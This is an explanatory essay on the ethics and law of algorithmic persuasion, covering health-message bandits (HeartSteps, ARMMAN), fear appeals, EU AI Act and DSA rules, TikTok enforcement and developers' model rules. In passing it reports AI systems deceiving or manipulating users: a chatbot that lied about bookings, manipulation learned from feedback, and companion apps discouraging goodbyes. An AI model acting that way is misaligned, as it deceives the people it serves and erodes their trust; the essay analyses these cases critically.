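A message can also mislead by what it omits. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who believes a claim but deliberately hides a true fact that the listener might count against it. If the listener has no strong reason to expect such hiding, Breakey thinks it usually wrongs them, even if the persuader is right that the fact would mislead them. For example, an agency might leave out how often vaccinated people still catch flu, fearing that patients would give this too much weight.

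Breakey accepts lack of space as an excuse for omitting an awkward fact, but an agency that sends many messages will eventually have room for it. People also reasonably expect more from their doctor's office than the one-sided account they expect from a salesman. Including a link to a frank leaflet in every reminder would answer most of this objection.

### An exercise app that learns when to speak

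Exercise mainly benefits the person who does it, so the justification for an exercise app has to come from its users. HeartSteps, which American researchers developed for inactive adults, sends suggestions to people who have chosen to use it. In the first trial, which Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019, 44 people used the app for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent either a suggestion suited to the weather, the time and the person's location, or nothing. This let the researchers compare how active people were in the next half-hour with and without a suggestion.

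A suggestion added about 35 steps to the usual 253, an increase of 14% that fell just short of statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest at the start and had largely worn off by the end.

In a later version, a bandit algorithm decides when to send a walking suggestion. A prompt may get someone walking now but make them more likely to ignore the app tomorrow. The designers therefore had the algorithm track how many prompts each person had recently received and withhold another when the expected loss of later interest outweighed the immediate benefit.

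Wilkinson's objection has little force against an app like this because its users, like Omar, asked for it. The objection would regain its force if an employer required staff to install the app, or if an insurer charged customers more for ignoring its prompts. The same algorithm would then be steering people according to a judgement about their lives that they might not share.

### Choosing which mothers to call

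ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, runs a service called mMitra that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of one or two minutes, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of a five-year AI project with ARMMAN, about 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they can't phone everyone, so an AI model chooses whom they call. Unlike the systems that pick the wording of flu reminders, this model selects the recipient, and a health worker handles the conversation.

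*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes the method, called a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm" with a state that depends on how much she has listened recently. Every week, the planner chooses *k* women to call. The model estimates how likely each woman is to move between states with and without a call. The bandit is "restless" because women can start or stop listening even when nobody calls them. The reward is the number of women listening, counted over the long run.

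Comparing every possible set of women would take too long, so the planner gives each woman a score called the Whittle index. The index is based on a hypothetical subsidy that the planner earns for each woman it doesn't call. A woman's index is the smallest subsidy that would make calling her and not calling her equally good options. A high index means a call is worth a lot. Each week, the health workers phone the *k* women with the highest scores.

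If the planner looks only one week ahead and earns 1 for each woman who listens, the index is simply the difference that a call makes to her chance of listening. The numbers here are invented:

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | 92% | 0.02 |
| Meena | 30% | 55% | 0.25 |
| Lata | 5% | 8% | 0.03 |

The health worker has one call to make and phones Meena. The real index also accounts for later weeks, so it is higher for a woman who tends to keep listening once she has started again.

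A new mother has no history, so the estimates have to come from other women. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) describes a version that divides women into 40 clusters and estimates one set of probabilities for each cluster. A woman's score therefore depends partly on how women like her behaved before she joined.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a seven-week test of the method that ARMMAN ran in 2021. In one group, the bandit chose about 225 women a week to call. In another, ARMMAN called the same number in rotation, and the health workers didn't know which group a woman was in. A third group got no calls from the trial. The researchers counted engagement drops, cases in which women who had been listening stopped. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The bandit group had 32.0% fewer than the group without calls and 28.3% fewer than the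 rotation group. These percentages work out to about 620 drops prevented by the bandit's calls and about 100 by the same number of calls in rotation.

Listening to a health message doesn't necessarily make someone healthier. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that no earlier work had linked the AI's choices to better health outcomes, and used a survey to compare what women knew and did. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reported that the AI-scheduled calls improved mothers' knowledge and their health behaviour, such as taking iron or calcium supplements after the birth. These outcomes matter more than minutes listened, though they don't show how many illnesses or deaths the calls prevented.

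### The women whom the model passes over

Lata still gets the automated messages, but nobody phones her because the model predicts that a call would hardly change what she does. She is also the woman most likely to miss the information. The index measures how much a call will change a woman's listening, not how badly she needs the advice, so a healthy woman who responds well to calls will rank above one with a dangerous pregnancy who doesn't.

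The prediction may also perpetuate itself. Suppose women in Lata's cluster rarely respond because their husbands keep the phone during the day. If the health workers stop calling these women, they collect no new evidence about them and never learn that an evening call would have worked. The model would then be what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performatively stable.

ARMMAN has a strong defence. Health workers can't call everyone, and choosing by rotation would have lost roughly 500 of the drops that the bandit prevented. A woman who stopped listening because ARMMAN ignored what it knew could also complain. But ARMMAN could combine the two methods. If it had given one call in ten to women in rotation and the benefits had scaled in proportion, it would still have prevented about 570 drops instead of 620. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the calls moved to rotation would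 be the ones the bandit ranked lowest. Every woman would then have some chance of a call, and the model would keep learning about women it would otherwise not select. ARMMAN could also respond to a persistently low score with a home visit or a call at another time of day.

Vaccination texts raise the same issue. In the trial by Buttenheim and colleagues, the "reserved" message raised vaccination among white patients but not among Black patients. Of the Black patients who received it, 30.4% got the shot, compared with 32.4% of those who received no study message. The difference in response between white and Black patients was statistically significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the first UCLA trial found that reminders worked about equally well across ethnic groups. A bandit algorithm with data on race could still learn from such figures to stop reminding Black patients,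 whereas an agency could ask why the message had failed and find one that worked.

The welfare, method and consent views are mainly about whether an influence wrongs the person who receives it, but Lata's complaint is that she receives too little. The public authority view addresses this complaint best, because someone decided to maximise the number of listeners instead of helping the women most at risk, and the women had no vote on that decision. ARMMAN is a charity without an elected mandate, but it could ask a panel of mothers how to weigh these aims.

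### Frightening people for a good cause

On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first lockdown, behavioural scientists advising the government wrote that a substantial number of people still didn't feel personally threatened enough by COVID-19. One option in their paper was to make complacent people feel more threatened, using "hard-hitting emotional messaging". The government later ran advertisements that showed patients in oxygen masks, and told viewers to look them in the eyes.

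Critics, including the journalist Laura Dodsworth in her 2021 book *A State of Fear*, accused the government of frightening people into obedience. In the scientists' defence, their paper said that such messages must also tell people how to reduce the threat, and it also recommended appeals to protect others. Fear was also a reasonable response to a disease that, within weeks, was killing hundreds of people a day in Britain.

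Fear appeals seem to work to some degree. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with larger effects when the message also told people how to protect themselves. Published studies may exaggerate the effect, as they do for nudges.

Noggle judges an appeal to fear by whether the fear suits the danger. The risk of dying from COVID-19 was far higher for a man of 80 than for a healthy student of 20. A message that made both feel in great personal danger would have misled the student, even if it kept him at home and saved his grandfather's life. The honest message for the student was that he could infect his grandfather. The risk to his grandfather is also the reason that counts under Mill's principle, so the government could ask the student to stay in without exaggerating his own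 risk.

A health agency also has to keep people's trust for the next campaign. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance worked poorly for both willingness and trust. A similar conflict arises when doctors talk to parents. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* describes research in which more children got vaccinated when the doctor announced, "Well, we have to do some shots", than when the doctor asked what the parents wanted. Critics of that research replied that the announcement approach damages trust and could lower vaccination in the end.

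The size of such losses is uncertain, and it is hard to separate the effect of Britain's advertisements on trust from the effects of everything else the government did during the pandemic. But an algorithm rewarded for this month's vaccinations would not account for lost trust at all. A health agency may have more to lose from that than anyone else who steers people, because it will need the same people to believe it in the next epidemic.

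### Chatbots for hesitant parents

Chatbots could answer each person's own worries instead of giving everyone the same slogan. In 2025, Zhiyuan Hou and colleagues reported a trial with 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in China. Some could use a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Within two weeks, 7.1% of these parents had got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without the chatbot.

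In a stricter test the same year, Neil Sehgal and colleagues assigned 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to talk with a chatbot for three minutes, read official health material or see nothing. The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with seeing nothing, but they did no better than the official material. The chatbots' effect had faded 15 days later, while the official material's effect lasted at least 45 days.

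The two trials' results are compatible, since a chatbot may help a lot where parents would otherwise get little information and add nothing where they already have a good leaflet. The trials also measured different outcomes. The Chinese researchers counted vaccinations and bookings, while the others asked about intentions. If a leaflet does as well, an agency has little reason to accept the risks of a persuasive chatbot, including the inaccurate claims that chatbots tend to make when they give as many facts as possible. The agency would do better to judge a health chatbot by whether it answers parents' questions correctly than by how many parents it persuades.

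### Which features carry the justification

One way to find out what justifies a flu reminder is to take its good features away one at a time.

A true vaccination message that is easy to ignore doesn't need to protect third parties to be justified. Few people would object to a reminder about tetanus, which doesn't spread between people. Protecting others matters when the operator goes further, for example by assigning appointments to people who never asked for them or by pressing those who have refused. Van den Hoven adds that any such measure should be effective and no more intrusive than necessary. That counts against asking vaccinated hospital staff to wear a red dot, because the dot exposes everyone without one to pressure from patients and colleagues.

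Patients need an easy way to stop the messages, because without one even a true reminder would become harassment for someone who had already decided. But an opt-out can't make up for a false message, since a patient who believes an invented warning about shortages sees no reason to use it.

A single reminder is easier to justify without a public mandate. A pharmacy may tell its own customers that it has flu shots, much as ARMMAN may call women who have enrolled in its service. A mandate is essential when an operator tries to change how a whole country behaves, as Britain's government did, or decides who will go without help that many people need.

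Truth is the hardest feature to do without. The reminders in these trials gained a few points at most, and honest wording achieved most of that. An exaggeration might bring an extra point or two, which an agency can measure straight away, but the agency may not find out for years how many people stopped believing what it says.

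## Where laws and AI developers draw the line

Unless a rule requires honesty, a health agency that gives up a percentage point or two of uptake to keep its messages honest does so by choice. The European Union has written the most detailed rules on steering people's behavior. China regulates recommendation algorithms directly, an American jury has ruled on the design of two video and photo apps, and AI developers have written rules for their own models. Whoever drafts such a rule has to choose what should decide a case: what the operator intended, what it hid, whom it harmed, what people agreed to, or how much power it has.

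### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
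3. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

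Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. It may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people's feedback rewarded them. Here the guidelines cite the paper in which Carroll, Chan and colleagues set out their four axes of manipulation. A chatbot like the one that learned to lie to simulated users about their bookings could therefore fall under the ban if it seriously harmed real users. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took proper precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

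The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanatory text, also extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The ban therefore doesn't depend on concealment, which agrees with the critics of the hidden-influence account.

The AI Act is meant to protect autonomy, but it bans an attack on autonomy only when further harm is likely to follow. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. Hausman and Welch's objection to the hidden toothbrushing broadcast would apply to the chatbot too. A message can therefore be legal under Article 5 and still wrong, but the limit is defensible for a law with such heavy fines, because officials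 would otherwise have to judge every attempt to make someone feel guilty.

Consent can make a technique acceptable. The guidelines allow a language course to use subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and freely agree. Recital 29 exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy or physical rehabilitation, that meets medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A mass vaccination campaign could hardly rely on this exemption if recipients never agreed to its messages. Under the recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't manipulative in itself, but a particular advertisement could still be banned.

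Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but nobody has to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may break Article 5(1)(a).

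Applied to the two running examples, the ban gives some odd results:

| Condition | The health agency's texts | The late-night video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A plain reminder uses none of the banned kinds. A false warning about shortages is deceptive, and Ruth's guilt message may be manipulative. | A good film at the top of the screen is fine. Learning when each viewer is least able to stop may be manipulative. |
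| Distorted decision | Likely for the false warning, if it brings in people who would have stayed at home | Possible, if viewers who meant to stop keep watching |
| Significant harm | Unlikely, since a flu shot is good for most people | Unlikely for an adult who loses an hour's sleep, but more plausible for a child who loses it every night |
| Probable result | Outside the ban | Outside the ban for most adults, possibly inside it for children |

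None of the four views would allow the false warning, but Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit it unless it persuaded patients whom the vaccine could seriously hurt. Other laws, such as those on medical consent, might still forbid it. Whether Article 5 prohibits the feed depends on how harm accumulates. The Commission lists insomnia among the possible results of addictive design and considers repeated or long-lasting effects more serious, but it also accepts that companies may pursue engagement in ways that respect autonomy and keep children safe.

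### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms whether or not they use AI. Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can violate this ban without causing significant harm. But the ban doesn't apply to practices that the EU's older consumer and data-protection laws already cover.

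Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. This gives people a real alternative, without which their consent to the personalised feed would mean little. However, the company can still make the personalised feed the default, and an unprofiled feed can have its own problems. The chronological feeds of 2020, for example, contained more untrustworthy content.

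Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to treating steering as a form of power. They require only the largest services to assess the risks their design creates for society, including risks from recommender systems, and to take effective steps to reduce them. A regulator can enforce these duties without first identifying a particular person the company has wronged.

The Commission used them against TikTok on 6 November 2026. It preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and limit the "rabbit hole" effect of its "For You" feed, which recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok can challenge the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit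 holes'* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and chose to focus on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day may be harmful, even though a single one is not. According to the Commission, TikTok's techniques for varying the feed don't work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on stated preferences, meaning what users explicitly say they want, instead of preferences revealed by signals such as viewing time.

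TikTok had already identified the problem in its own risk report. Isola (2026) writes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company rated a broad group of risks, including this one, "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. TikTok based the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removal counts don't cover the videos that are allowed to stay, so they can't show whether someone is getting a fifth video on the same sad theme. A better measure would be how often, and for how long, users receive such sequences.

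TikTok has disputed similar charges before. It called the Commission's February 2026 preliminary findings about infinite scrolling and other addictive features "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

The November findings are also meant to prepare the way for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Because of the word "solely", a company could comply by giving children's stated wishes a tiny weight that hardly changes the feed.

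### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposal's general ban on interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, closing the gap that article leaves. A regulator would not have to show intent or significant harm.

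"Economic behaviour" could include using a free video app. The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The viewer who watches one more film at one in the morning would be making such a decision, although she pays nothing.

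The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to this blacklist without new legislation. A blacklist avoids the philosophical dispute because nobody has to define manipulation to recognise a fake notification. Its weakness is that an algorithm can find techniques that aren't on the list.

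The proposal's main requirement for autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. The digital-rights group EDRi, where she is a policy adviser, argues in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that such features should be off by default. The Commission considered and rejected that option, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that their annoyance became an argument against privacy law.

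The research on defaults supports her, since it suggests that most viewers will leave a feature on if it is on by default, even when they can switch it off. An off switch would still help those who want to limit their own use, like the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The Commission could keep that benefit and rely less on users' effort by having the app ask each new user once whether they want the feature on, with neither answer preselected.

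The proposal does less to restrict personal targeting. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising contains no such ban and mainly protects minors and sensitive data. The proposal would also expand the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose misfortune or circumstances are grave enough to impair their judgement. That might cover someone recently bereaved, but probably not someone who is just tired late at night.

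### A Los Angeles jury and China's regulators

American law has no general ban on manipulative feeds, so people who say a feed harmed them have sued for negligence. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube heavily since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers challenged the design of the apps because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Both companies disputed the verdict, which doesn't bind other courts, but thousands of similar claims were pending at the time.

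Under negligence law, a person whose life a feed has damaged can win compensation if the company failed to take reasonable care. The threat of many such awards may lead the company to change the feed's design for everyone. But a viewer who loses an hour's sleep gets no compensation, and the company remains free to choose what its system maximises.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies from using algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that a service has attached to them. Companies whose services can shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. China's rules for human-like AI services, first published in draft in December 2025, address chatbots that act as companions. The draft barred providers from designing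 services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The exit requirement would rule out the messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye.

Some of these protections are stronger than Europe's. But the 2022 rules also require recommendation services to promote "mainstream" values, so the government limits how companies steer people while directing that steering toward its own goals. Registration makes operators answerable to the state, and citizens can't change the state's goals through free elections. This is close to the "digital authoritarianism" that Benn and Lazar warned about.

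### Rules that AI developers write for themselves

Laws mostly judge a system by what it does to people, whereas developers can also try to train a model not to manipulate them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, comes close to the view that steering is wrong when it gets around people's reasoning. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

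Ruth's guilt message would probably fail that test. The fact-heavy persuasion that worked best in the British experiments is harder to judge. Anthropic's honesty rules forbid false claims, but an AI can also make true claims faster than people can check them. These rules cover only what Claude itself tells people. Under the constitution, Claude should instead weigh the likely harms and benefits when a customer asks for help with a persuasive campaign.

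OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, and an instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This is closer to the consent view, and it gives a model reason to respect a user who says goodbye. It doesn't fully settle the case of Alice, who asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse it, because both of her requests are instructions.

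An earlier version of the Model Spec, from 2025, was more specific. It allowed persuasive political writing for broad audiences but prohibited content designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. Exploiting people's weak points should be prohibited, but personalisation hardly mattered in the British experiments, so such a rule still lets any campaign use the most effective method.

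In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to and could change what people believed and did. How often it used these techniques didn't reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a developer has to measure both, as Shen and colleagues' results also suggest.

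The companies write these rules, interpret them and can change them. The rules also cover what general-purpose models do, so they don't restrain the ordinary ranking algorithm of a video feed, although Google runs one of the largest such feeds.

### Weak influence and steering by governments

A campaign that moves 1% of voters is a difficult case for the AI Act. The European Commission counts the number of people affected when it judges how serious a harm is, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". The campaign in the earlier example damaged an election but did little harm to any of the 100,000 voters who switched.

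Other European rules cover part of this gap. The largest platforms must assess their effects on elections under the DSA, and the AI Act places extra requirements on systems intended to influence how people vote. The EU's regulation on political advertising allows campaigns to target people online only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly consented to have used for this purpose. But a chatbot company could slightly favour one side of a debate in millions of private conversations without targeting anyone or selling an advertisement, and it could deny that it intended to influence a vote.

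Governments face fewer restrictions than companies. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders and the DSA applies to online services, so neither would cover a ministry that texts its citizens. The AI Act covers public bodies, except in areas such as national security and defence, but each member state decides whether its authorities can be fined. The Act's requirement of significant harm also favours a government that deceives people for their own good. A health ministry that sent a false warning about shortages would therefore answer mainly to its own country's courts, press and voters, who would first have to find out what its algorithm had sent.
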